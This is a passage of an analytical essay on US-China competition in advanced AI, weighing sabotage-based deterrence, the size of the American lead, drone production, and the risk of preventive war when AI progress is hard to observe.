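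Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a recursion is a usable red line. They say most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. No state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, for example, even though Washington has never specified how much damage would bring a nuclear response. They also argue that sabotage does not depend on attribution, because it can wreck a project even if no one identifies the saboteur.

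The argument about attribution is right about the project itself, but it overlooks what the victim might do next. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which Hendrycks and his co-authors count as useful cover for a saboteur. But an innocent failure could also look like sabotage. If an important training run collapsed in California during a standoff over Taiwan, American officials would have to decide whether China had escalated the crisis by sabotaging it.

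Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Russia's partial mobilisation in July 1914 was a similar signal. It sobered Bethmann Hollweg, but it also strengthened the German generals' case for mobilising.

Their best defence is that most of these dangers come from the race itself, not from their proposal. Spies will watch foreign laboratories and hackers will prepare attacks on them regardless of what anyone writes about deterrence. But that does not mean governments should build a doctrine around striking first. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

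The two camps therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to leave them exposed, so that no country can safely bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect them, so that an attack would look pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Exposed data centres might reassure a rival that fears being left behind, but they would also be easier to attack if reassurance failed. Protection makes most sense if sudden dominance is unlikely, because a rival then needs less reassurance.

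### How large is the American lead?

The American lead over China appears to be a matter of months, and Wildeford and Delaney put it at about six. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and think American export controls have not been enough to stop China moving towards rough parity. Both assessments reflect the state of AI in 2025, and the gap may have changed since.

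Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how capable its AI is. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with more chips could progress much faster than a rival with equally good models.

A short lag could also become more serious if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a country six months behind would lack what now takes five years to develop. Hendrycks and Khoja raise this possibility in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, arguing that a country that fully automated its research might leap ahead to superintelligence even if it started with only a small lead.

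Mazarr doubts that any country will make such a leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and to need years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power. Such gradual change would ease the commitment problem, because the rival could keep the peace by conceding a little at a time. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in equal steps over eight years, peace can be worth up to about 6.7 to it instead of 3.7, more than the 5 it would get from war.

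### Adoption and the finish line

An article in Lawfare argues that "race" is the wrong word because AI competition has no finish line. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, divides the competition into five contests, including economic adoption and military use. A country could lead in one and trail in another. One practical reason, according to Fearon, is that although an AI system might have brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, someone must still build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of small disputes about how to do it.

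Drone production shows that the country with the best AI model may not have the strongest military. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, while the Pentagon's December 2025 plan was for 300,000 by 2027. Many of the Chinese drones are civilian, but the factories could be useful in a war. Ferguson also thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's.

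If adoption matters most, a government in second place has less reason to panic. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy counts as much as having the best model. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might even be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. Bombing those companies' laboratories would defeat that strategy.

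AI could also weaken the older motive for preventive war that Westad describes, which is Chinese leaders' worry that their country is at its peak and its workforce is shrinking. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI agents to turn "capital into labor". If they are right, a smaller workforce would matter less, and Beijing would have less reason to think it must settle the Taiwan question soon.

But a temporary lead could tempt the country that has it to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the overall risk of war to be low, but consider a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. By the earlier arithmetic, if a leader has a 0.8 chance of winning now and expects only 0.4 once its rival catches up, war is worth 7 to it and peace at most 5.5. With a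 nuclear-sized cost of 0.6, war is worth only 2. Fear of retaliation should therefore restrain the country ahead as well as the one behind, at least from open war. It is less likely to prevent sabotage that a government hopes to keep secret.

On this evidence, the AI race gives both countries a weaker reason for preventive war than Germany thought it had in 1914. The lead in AI models is short, its military value is uncertain, and a war would do far more damage. That judgement depends on leaders seeing the situation roughly as it is.

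### Windows that nobody can measure

AI progress is much harder to follow than Russia's railway building was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that this progress depends on more than computing power, chips and data centres. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

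A country might not notice that a rival's breakthrough of this kind had left it less time to act. An American laboratory might automate its research inside buildings that China had been watching for years, with no visible change. China would not start a preventive war over a danger it had not noticed. But once its leaders knew this could happen, seeing no change at a laboratory would no longer reassure them. Modest claims of progress would also be hard to believe, because developers who feared sabotage would have a reason to understate how far they had got.

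A state that misjudges a rival's progress can also see a window for preventive war that doesn't exist. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to superintelligence, when China is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Boasts about AI can lead to the same mistake. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell what its AI could do in a war, but he admits that Washington has less influence over such claims than companies trying to attract investors do.

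In the commitment problem, the choice between war and peace can depend on one uncertain estimate. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.6. If it stays at 0.6, peace can be worth up to 7.3. War then looks better only if the state thinks the fall is more than about 64 per cent likely. Two intelligence officers might study the same photographs and put that likelihood at 50 and 80 per cent, in which case the first would recommend peace and the second war.

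Patell and Guest find some hope in this uncertainty. If a government doubts that dominance is possible, that its rival will achieve it, or that it would last, modest evidence of restraint might be enough to keep it from attacking. The dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September could help if each side reported, for example, how much AI research its laboratories do without human supervision. These reports would be difficult to check. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections to expose secrets neither side would give up, because military and civilian AI look so alike.

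These reports would need to become routine before a crisis. If Chinese leaders first heard during a standoff over Taiwan that an American company had automated its research, they might have only days to judge whether it was true, and the people telling them might include generals who already wanted to fight.
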